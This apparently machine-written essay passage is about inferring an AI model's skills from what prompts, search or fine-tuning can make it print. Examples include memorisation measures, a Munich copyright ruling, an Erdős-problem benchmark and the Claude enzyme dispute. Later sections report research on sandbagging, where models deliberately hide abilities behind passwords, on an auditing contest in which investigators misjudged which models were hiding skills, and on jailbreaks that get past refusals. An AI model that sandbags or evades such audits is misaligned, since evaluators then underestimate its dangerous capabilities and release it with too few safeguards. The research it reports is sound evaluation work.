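A hint that the product ends in 008 also supplies about 10 bits, which helps a blind guesser as much as 1,000 attempts would. Searching for a prompt can help far more than keeping the best of 1,000 answers to the bare question. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold about 312 bits, enough to encode the whole product many times over.

### Text that a model has stored

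When the output is a passage of text, the usual question is whether the model memorised it during training. Schwarzschild and colleagues compare two earlier definitions. A passage from the training data is *discoverably memorised* if the model prints the rest exactly when given the beginning. It is *extractably memorised* if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model print it.

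They object to both the discoverable and the extractable definitions of memorisation. The test for discoverable memorisation misses a passage whose exact continuation is only the model's second choice, and a company can evade it with a small change to the product. The definition of extractable memorisation allows the prompt to contain the passage itself, a loophole that Carlini and colleagues had conceded in a footnote.

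Their own measure, the adversarial compression ratio, closes the loophole by charging for the length of the prompt. For a model *M* and a text *y*, it is:

ACR(*M*, *y*) = |*y*| / |*x*\*|

Schwarzschild and colleagues count a training text *y* as memorised if the ratio |*y*|/|*x*\*| is above 1, where |*y*| is the length of the text in tokens and |*x*\*| is the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model print exactly *y* under greedy decoding. A prompt that spells the text out doesn't pass this threshold, because it is longer than the text. In "Repeat: 13,816,008", the number takes five tokens in a vocabulary like Llama's and the whole prompt takes about seven, so that prompt gives a ratio of about 0.7.

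In one example, researchers asked a Llama 2 chat model for a famous quote and searched for extra tokens that would make it give a particular one, which begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius" and ends by preferring the ridiculous to the boring. Two tokens were enough, "Iron" and "imper". If the quote is 24 tokens long, the ratio of quote tokens to added tokens is 24 / 2 = 12. Counting the six or so tokens of the request as well lowers it to 24 / 8 = 3. The search had put the first letters of the quote into the prompt, but the model supplied the rest.

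Nobody can try every prompt, so Schwarzschild and colleagues estimate the shortest one by search. Their program starts with five random tokens and runs up to 200 rounds of the gradient-based method. It then starts again with one token fewer if the model prints the text, or five more if it doesn't. A better search might find a shorter prompt, so the estimated ratio can be too low but never too high, and a passage that scores below 1 may still be memorized.

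They tested the measure on four kinds of text, using the Pythia models, whose training text is public:

| Text | Was it in the training data? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotes | yes, many times over | Pythia-1.4B had memorised almost half |
| Wikipedia sentences | yes | some memorised |
| Associated Press sentences from November 2023 | no, published later | no shorter prompt found |
| 100 strings of random tokens | no | no shorter prompt found |

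The result for random strings was nearly certain in advance. By the counting limit, at most about one string in 50,000 has a prompt shorter than itself, so for any model the chance of finding even one among 100 was at most about 0.2%. The news sentences are a more serious test, because ordinary English is predictable and a model might have compressed it without having seen it. The models tested didn't, but they were mostly small, the largest with 12 billion parameters. A much stronger model predicts ordinary English better, so a ratio slightly above 1 might show only good prediction. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest replacing the threshold of 1 with the ratio that an ordinary file-compression program achieves on the same text.

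Predictability may also explain some of the Wikipedia results. For example, Pythia had memorised the sentence "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." Many short articles about old buildings have the same form, so the model may have stored the pattern and needed the prompt only for the details.

The measure works well at detecting stored text that someone has tried to hide. When Schwarzschild and colleagues told Llama 2 not to give famous quotes, it refused a plain request for one, but a few optimised tokens still made it print that quote. They also trained a small model on 4,000 questions and answers about invented writers, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but for a considerable share of them, a prompt shorter than the answer still made the model print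 it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues make an exception for prompts such as "count from 1 to 1000". The output is about 2,000 tokens and the prompt about six, a ratio of around 300, yet it would be odd to say that the model had memorised the list. They treat such cases as a grey area outside their concern with copyright. The exception matters for judging skill because a high ratio shows that the model supplied most of the output, but not whether it recalled the text or worked it out. A tester can find out by changing the request, for example to counting from 38,214 in steps of seven. A model can usually do this if it has a method, but not if it has only a stored list.

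A low ratio isn't evidence that a model lacks a skill either. The question "What is 4,738 × 2,916?" takes about ten tokens and its answer five, so the ratio is 0.5 even for a model that multiplies perfectly.

### Song lyrics in a Munich court

On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I had to decide what a model's output proves about the model. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI, claiming that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had stored the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken".

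The prompts were questions such as "What is the chorus of the song [title]?" According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, a legal commentary, the court went from output to model in these steps:

- Simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics almost word for word.
- The passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence.
- Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training.
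- GEMA did not have to show where in the model the text was. It was enough that the model could generate probable sequences in which a reader would recognise the lyrics.

The models had also invented some lines, mostly at the beginnings and ends, but the court held that the originals were still recognisable.

The inference that the model had memorized the passages is sound. They are too long to have been reproduced by chance, and a song's title does not supply its text. The prompts were also very different from the soft prompts that Jiang and Haghtalab used to make GPT-2 reproduce news sentences published long after its training. If a rights holder had used prompts like those in court, the output would not have been evidence of what the model had stored.

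The two sides disagreed more about how to describe what the model contains. OpenAI argued that its models hold statistical patterns rather than texts, and that users' prompts determine the output. BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* also reports the defence's argument that the model itself produces only probabilities and that picking tokens afterwards adds randomness. That is true of every output of every language model, so it doesn't explain why the outputs kept matching the real lyrics.

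The court held that the form of storage makes no legal difference. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, another commentary, reports that the court treated the parameters as a "reproduction in any form", even if they record the lyrics only as probability values. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that the EU exception for text and data mining applied, holding that the exception covers temporary analysis and not lasting copies inside a model. It held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs, and dismissed GEMA's claims based on moral rights.

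OpenAI appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (April 2026) reported the company's objection that the court misunderstood how models work, because they keep no copies of their training data that anyone could simply call up.

The same court went further in a second case, which GEMA brought against Suno, whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) summarizes the court's reasoning that the model copies the original because people can get the original out of it. The judges compared this to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a picture or a recording imperfectly. According to the same report, the ruling contradicts a British court's decision in a case between Getty Images and Stability AI.

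The summary does not hold as a general rule, because anybody can get a chat model to print any lyrics by pasting them into the prompt. It holds only if the prompt did not supply the text, and the questions put to ChatGPT clearly did not supply it.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

Unsolved mathematics problems protect unusually well against outside help, because nobody has an answer to put into the prompt. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, published a test built on this idea. Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester who runs a website cataloguing the problems Paul Erdős posed or popularised, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He included only conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

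A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Guessing whether a conjecture is true would succeed half the time, but a guess doesn't count without a proof. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends when the model succeeds, has spent $300 or has worked for 72 hours. The model has no internet access, but it can use Lean, other mathematical software and 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

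A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 2 out of 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0. Astra also settled a third conjecture, problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because the solution cost $405 at Astra's real prices. They had metered its spending at another model's prices, which were about half as high, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's.

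They then spent more money, less systematically. Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures, and the compute cost over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the official run. The last column below applies the earlier method for a 95% lower bound to each conjecture's record:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Lower bound on success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | 10% |
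| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | 61% |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | 2% |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | 2% |

The bounds are rough because the attempts had different budgets and set-ups. Still, repeating an attempt at a single problem can separate a result the model reaches dependably from one it reached once, though it can't show that the skill extends to other problems. Astra can disprove conjecture 74 fairly reliably. For conjecture 548, the record shows only that it found a proof in one of three attempts.

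If Astra were reciting one stored proof, we would expect it to repeat that proof when it solved a problem more than once. After what they call a superficial first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that its six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do its four proofs of problem 126. Its two disproofs of problem 1, however, were essentially the same.

These results don't show that Astra can solve open problems in general. It had no success on the other 63 conjectures, and Epoch ran two to five attempts to completion on 56 of them. The failures are weak evidence too, because a model may find an argument but be unable to write it in Lean within the budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case from outside the test, in which an OpenAI model's proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly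 because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

The protection against outside help weakens as people publish solutions. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch's rule for later models is to drop every conjecture solved before the model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest.

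### The model, or the model and its checker

A checker such as Lean changes what a low success rate means. If a model finds a valid proof with probability *p* in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that proves a theorem once in 100 attempts on average has a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 300. Without a checker, somebody would have to find that proof among 300 plausible ones. Lean can check them all, so the model and Lean together almost always find a valid proof, even though the model alone fails 99 times in 100.

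One can argue that the whole system, model and checker together, deserves the credit. A sceptic can reply that a model with many attempts and a checker differs only in degree from Harding and Sharadin's imaginary program that picks tokens at random. Given unlimited time and Lean to check its output, that program would print every proof and settle any conjecture that can be settled, yet nobody would credit it with mathematical skill.

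The difference in degree is very large, however, and testers can measure it by changing the model and keeping the same checker. All five models had the same Lean tools, papers and limits, and four of them settled nothing. The checker alone therefore can't explain Astra's two solutions, and the model made the difference. This is Aaronson's waterfall test with the model in the waterfall's place.

But the comparison doesn't show that Astra would have managed without Lean. During an attempt, the model can compile a draft, read the error messages and revise, so one official attempt may include hundreds of failed drafts. The score measures what Astra can do with Lean, a $300 budget and 72 hours. To learn what the model can do without that feedback, a tester would have to take away Lean, ask for one finished proof and mark it afterwards. The First Proof project came closer to this. It used ten problems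 whose solvers had never published their proofs, and thirty expert referees marked 39 submissions from four AI systems, written in ordinary mathematical language. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed, but counting a problem as solved when any of the four systems solves it is again selecting among attempts.

It also matters whether checking an output requires already having the answer. A tester with a calculator can pick the right product out of 1,000 outputs only by working it out first, but Lean can recognise a valid proof of a conjecture that nobody has proved. People can therefore use the model and Lean together on new problems, and it seems reasonable to call this a skill of the combined system. For the model itself, the fair claim is its success rate per attempt, reported with the number of attempts and the tools used.

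A checker also has to be hard to fool, because a system that keeps submitting until something is accepted will find mistakes in the checker as well as proofs, just as a prompt search exploits its score. Epoch uses a program called Comparator, which rechecks the whole proof in an environment the model can't touch and accepts it only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture from Lean's three standard axioms. Other tests of open problems require an object, such as a graph, that a special program can verify. One of them, HorizonMath, accepts a formula if it matches a reference number to high precision, so it also needs a language model to reject answers that merely write the number in.

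### Did Claude find the enzymes by itself?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The claim depends on a single output, and the dispute that followed is about outside help.

Anthropic writes in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues give the technical details in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The researchers had copies of Claude survey the genes around these enzymes in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One copy noticed that an unusual enzyme in very large viruses, called jumbo phages, sat next to a long row of repeated DNA units and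 a partner gene. Yoon and colleagues write that, according to the session records, Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They call this family of enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. Nobody yet knows what ARTs do.

About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The enzyme was already known, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged this and claimed to have discovered only the pattern beside it.

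Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had been studying the same systems for four years and had found the repeats more than a year earlier, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Irish Times. By his account, he came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he advised filed a patent in 2023 that included them. His group had not published its findings, but it had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes while using it for coding, drafting and administration. The group had also shared its analysis of a 2022 experiment that Claude later used to support the discovery. New York Times reporters reviewed messages and files that seem to confirm how heavily Mestre's research involved Claude.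 Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about these systems.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team has no access to them. Mestre concedes he can't show that anyone took his work. Scripps News reported that by October he thought it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

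Some odd pattern was likely to turn up by chance among 3,500 enzymes, but a row of repeats that a second group had independently thought worth years of study is very unlikely to be an accident. Outside help is harder to rule out. Claude might have learned of Mestre's work in training, which Anthropic denies. It might have read about the enzymes in public text such as the patent, though it isn't clear that this would have revealed the repeats. Or the scientists might have steered it. They gave the agents five example enzymes and, according to the Irish Times, did not describe their precise prompts. People also decided which of the 20 candidates to test and announce.

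The session records favour Anthropic's account, because a model that found the repeats in the DNA needn't have read about them. Yoon and colleagues also report signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, but the model would have these signals whether or not it had seen a draft that described where to look.

Publishing the prompts and the full records would help most. An easier check is to ask the same model without the database. If it can describe a row of repeats beside these enzymes, the model already contained the finding before the search began. If it can't, the question stays partly open, because models sometimes contain facts that they almost never print. The cleanest experiment would use a pattern that Claude couldn't have learned from a Copenhagen draft. Researchers could insert an invented row of repeats beside some other gene in a copy of the database, give the agents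 the original prompts and see whether they report it.

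## Judging unwillingness and danger from what a model can be made to print

People sometimes accuse a model of holding an answer back because a prompt later made it print that answer, or call a model dangerous because a prompt made it print something harmful. Both judgements assume that the model has the skill to work out what it printed, so neither follows if the prompt supplied the output.

### When a wrong answer counts as bad intent

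OpenAI's early model Codex wrote computer code. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced it, proposes a way to tell a model that can't do better from one that could do better and doesn't. The Codex researchers call a model "intent misaligned" if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, and both of these hold:

- The model is capable of outputting A.
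- The model is capable of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B.

Latent ability counts as capability. A tester can establish it with prompts, a little further training (fine-tuning) or changes to the model's internals, as long as the technique draws out abilities the model already has "rather than adding new capabilities". The researchers use "intent" loosely and acknowledge that it is unclear to what extent a model like Codex has intent.

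Whether a wrong answer counts as bad intent depends on what we accept as evidence that the model could have given the right one. Suppose a model is asked for a product, with no help in the prompt, and answers 13,816,018 instead of 13,816,008. The user wants the correct product, and almost any chat model can tell that. If any prompt could establish capability, "Repeat: 13,816,008" would be enough, and this error would count as bad intent, as would every other mistake by every model that can copy.

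The clause prevents this only if A is a kind of output rather than a single string. If A is the string 13,816,008, the model meets the definition, because the copy prompt uses an ability the model already has. If A is "the correct product of whatever numbers the user gives", the copy prompt doesn't show whether the model can produce A, and the clause excludes prompts that teach the model to multiply.

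Treating A as a kind of output causes a problem for tasks like programming. Users want code that works, but they also want it to be short, readable and fast, so they prefer working code only if everything else is equal. To show bad intent, a tester would have to show that the model could have done better on everything the user wanted at once. Multiplication doesn't raise this problem, because only correctness matters.

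Testing the condition about distinguishing situations also takes many cases. A model that guessed at random whether a user wanted correct or buggy code would be right about half the time, and a tester could pick out the correct guesses as proof that it understood.

The Codex researchers tested their definition on 158 programming problems. They wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 problems. Each prompt showed the model three solved examples, either all correct or all subtly wrong, and then a new problem. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

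The evidence of capability here is good, because the prompts with correct examples improved results across the whole set and never included the problem being scored. The evidence that Codex could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because the researchers assumed they could easily fine-tune it to detect the instruction but didn't try. Buggy examples might also have confused the model, though the researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, since Codex had trained on plenty of buggy code.

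### Doing arithmetic without printing it

Under the Codex definition, a model is also capable of X if it can do some task Y that we know requires doing X. For example, adding three-digit numbers seems to require adding single digits, so a model that got three-digit sums right and single-digit sums wrong would look as if it were holding back.

However, it is hard to tell from a model's outputs alone that one task requires another. A model could have stored the three-digit sums, or could use a method that never adds single digits separately. At most, the tester knows that the model computes something that implies the single-digit sums.

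A model might also add 7 and 8 correctly as a step in a longer sum but fail to answer "What is 7 + 8?", because the part that adds the digits isn't connected to the part that prints the answer. Similarly, native speakers follow grammatical rules that they can't state, and we don't take this as a sign that they are hiding the rules.

Knowledge that a model can't print may still be dangerous, because the model might use it in a plan. But to say that a model held an answer back, we have to show that it could have given the answer. A probe finds that Gemma ranks "Volvo Buses" above the wrong answers, but the model doesn't print it in 1,000 attempts, so we haven't shown that it could have given that answer.

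### Skills locked behind a password

To find out which methods reveal hidden skills, researchers need models that they know have a hidden skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. It contains no information about the answer, so if it raises the score, the skill must have come from the model.

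Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs for some "reasonable" prompt. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself effectively provide the capability. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't. For the same reason, correct answers to a prompt that contains the full multiplication table don't show that a model can multiply.

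They then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password, mostly by fine-tuning the model on correct worked answers, which they call demonstrations. The main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They used 40% of each set of problems to lock the model, 30% to try to recover its skills, 20% to score the results, and 10% to train the weak model.

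On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. After training on good demonstrations, the models scored nearly as well without the password as with it on every task except explaining bugs.

Several results suggest that the fine-tuning recovered the skills rather than taught them:

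- One worked solution can't teach a model to solve thousands of other competition problems.
- Demonstrations from one area usually brought back performance in other areas, even when each area had its own password. In a model locked on both code and mathematics, training on one also unlocked the other.
- Training on a few of the *weak* model's answers raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks, and those answers contained little skill to learn.

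Without demonstrations, rewarding the locked model for correct answers recovered most of its hidden performance in code and bug explanations, but only if the model already got enough answers right to reward. When the locked model imitated a very weak one, it found too few correct solutions to the mathematics problems, and the method did much worse.

Skills hidden by accident or by the model itself may be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a toy task and found that models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover the skill as models locked afterwards. They also caution that their models had trained specifically to do the tasks well when given the password, which may have made the hidden skill easier to recover.

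People who study this use the word sandbagging for deliberate underperformance. Other researchers have since looked for methods that work from inside the model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, report that Hofstätter and colleagues had found in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) that fine-tuning brought hidden skills back, while adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity failed. Le and colleagues instead moved one internal coordinate to about the value it has when the model answers honestly. They measured success by the share of the gap that this closed:

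recovery = (score afterwards − locked score) / (honest score − locked score)

If a model scores 80% unlocked and 40% locked, a method that brings the locked model to 78% has recovered 95% of the difference. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, Le and colleagues' method recovered between 94% and 101%, about the same as fine-tuning.

The best evidence that the method did not teach the models anything is that it was set up with grade-school science questions and then recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects, which those questions can't have supplied. However, the coordinate that mattered differed depending on whether researchers had prompted the models to underperform, fine-tuned them to do so, or trained them to do so with rewards. A method set up for one cause could therefore miss another.

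### Trying to catch a model that holds back

Recovering a skill that researchers have hidden is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and another team had to say which ones were hiding skills. The locked models imitated a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

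In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read the models' outputs, try prompts and examine internal activity. In the second, they had 80 more hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how confident they were that each model was hiding a skill:

| Model | Hiding a skill? | Confidence before fine-tuning | Confidence after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | yes | 25% | 96% |
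| Oak | yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | no | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | no | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | no | 95% | 95% |

They judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

Most of the early mistakes came from trying many prompts on each model and treating a surprising improvement as a sign that the model had been holding back. But honest models also improved, often by as much or more, even with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. Comparing a suspect model with one known to be honest didn't help, because different models responded to different prompts. Cedar, which was hiding its skill, gained less from prompting than two honest models did.

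Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration worked much better. It always raised the locked models' scores to at least what they were with the password. It also raised the scores of some honest models, one of them by ten percentage points on graduate-level science questions.

Some of the gains came from copying rather than hidden skill. The largest were in tic-tac-toe, where most models' scores rose to nearly 100%. Taylor and colleagues explain that the program they played against always made the same moves, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The training had the same effect as a copy prompt. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models had been hiding their skill at the game.

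Oak shows a less obvious version of the problem. Researchers had hidden its ability at computer security puzzles, and the password raised its score on them by 13 points. Analysis after the contest showed that fine-tuning on one demonstration would have raised the score by about 35 points. More than half of that larger gain came from something other than the hidden skill, so anyone who used it to estimate how much ability had been hidden would have overestimated.

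A useful control is to apply the same method to a model that is answering honestly. If the honest model improves as much as the suspect one, the method may be adding ability or correcting ordinary mistakes. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a version of this control. It looks for attention heads where an alteration reveals hidden ability but has little effect on accuracy when the model is honest.

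Even when a tester has properly recovered a skill, the recovery doesn't show why the model wasn't using it. Oak's "password" was the number of spaces used to indent the list of available tools. A quirk in training could make a model depend on such formatting without any unwillingness. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The introductions didn't contain the answers, so those models could evidently have done better. But the models may only have been imitating how people write in such conversations.

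### Harmful words and harmful help

Prompt search can also make a model print harmful sentences, as Cherepanova and Zou showed with threats and insults, but the searcher has to supply the sentence as the target. Someone who makes a model print a particular set of instructions for making a poison this way already had the instructions, so the output gives them nothing new.

Text that a model is forced to print can still do harm when something acts on it automatically. If a program runs whatever commands a model prints, a prompt that makes the model print a command to delete files is dangerous, even if the model knows very little about computers. This is a security fault in the whole system, and the remedy is to restrict which commands the program will run.

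The worry about dangerous knowledge is that somebody will ask for help they couldn't otherwise get and receive an answer that works. Models usually refuse such requests, and a prompt that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks leave the content of the answer to the model, so the copying objection doesn't apply to them, but the answer may still be wrong.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how often such answers are right. Since grading instructions for weapons is difficult, they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, for example by instructing or training them to turn down mathematics problems. They then applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers, comparing the results with the original model's accuracy:

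jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The accuracy figures cover only the questions that the model answered, so failing to get an answer didn't lower a jailbreak's score. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 normally got 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems right. One jailbreak cut this by 91%, to about 8%. Other methods barely reduced accuracy, so the refusal training had left the ability intact. How often a jailbreak got an answer was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct.

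They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training by rewording school math problems to mention crimes and weapons. Two jailbreaks got the model to answer over 99% of these problems, but its accuracy was as much as 26% lower than on similar problems about unicorns and magic potions. In one example, a model correctly calculated a difference of 20 kilograms in a problem about workers paid in cargo. After a jailbreak, it answered 7 when the same calculation appeared in a story about drug smuggling.

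Jailbreaking seems to impair the strongest models much less than weaker ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe not to rely on jailbreaks making it less capable.

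This disagrees with Nikolić and colleagues, who found that the tax stayed about the same as Llama models grew from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Both results may be right, because the studies used different jailbreaks and the largest Llama model was far weaker than Opus 4.6. The later study attributes its result partly to stronger models coping better with convoluted prompts.

Accuracy fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed only recall. Averaged over the Claude models, it fell by 21.8% on the set that demanded the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the set that demanded the least. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they had only five sets of questions. In a preliminary test on a longer task that required the model to take actions, the average loss was 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals.

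These scores are much better evidence of a dangerous ability than a harmful string, because the questions don't give away the answers and the models got most of them right. But the scores measure usable help only indirectly, since the models chose among listed options and didn't have to write a procedure that works. How dangerous a model is also depends on what the requester could do without it. Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether the same help was available elsewhere, such as through an internet search. A direct test would give two groups the same harmless task, comparable to the dangerous one, with the model available to one group and only the internet to the other, and compare how well they did.

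If the requester has to paste in the whole answer, the model adds nothing to the danger. If the requester pastes in a public textbook and the model turns it into a plan that the requester couldn't have written, the model has added to the danger, even though it lacked the knowledge at the start. A model's success with a prompt that supplies the method can therefore be good evidence that someone could misuse the model, even when it is poor evidence that the model has the skill itself.

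### Elicitation in safety tests

Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a score that is too low could lead them to release it with too few. Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on examples of the test task before trusting a low score, to remove any sandbagging. They recommend this even though it sometimes raises honest models' scores, because removing possible sandbagging is easier than proving it.

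Researchers use several rules to keep the answer out of the elicitation. In the contest, a password could contain no information about how to solve the task, and it had to raise the score by at least ten percentage points. The improvement also had to be repeatable and statistically significant on 100 samples. Without these conditions, the team that prepared the models could have used a helpful hint as the password and presented the improvement as a hidden skill.

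Another rule is to tune on one set of questions and score on another. Greenblatt and colleagues did this, and the attention-head study set aside 400 MMLU questions for training and tuning. In the contest, however, the investigators fine-tuned a model through many rounds on one demonstration, then picked the round that gave the largest improvement on the test itself. That choice may account for some of the improvement in honest models.

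Zhu and colleagues likewise asked each question in ten ways and, for each combination of jailbreak and question set, kept the way that scored highest. They had reason to try all ten, because no single way was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. Keeping only the highest scores probably inflates the results slightly, so they are better suited to a cautious estimate of what an attacker might achieve than to a claim that the model has the skill.

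The demonstrations also have to be good enough. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weak model, the locked models did better than the weak model but often stayed far below what they could do with the password. They point out that this weakens conclusions from tests such as one Anthropic ran in 2024, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to bring out any dangerous abilities. If a model has skills beyond those of anyone who can write demonstrations for it, a low score after fine-tuning doesn't show that it lacks those skills.

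Greenblatt and colleagues define having a capability in terms of what prompts can bring out, so their definition covers what someone could get from a model through a chat service. It leaves out skills that a model lacks but could learn from a little fine-tuning, which anyone with the necessary equipment can do if the developer publishes the weights. Someone accusing the model of holding back needs to know whether the training revealed a skill or taught it, but the danger is almost the same either way.
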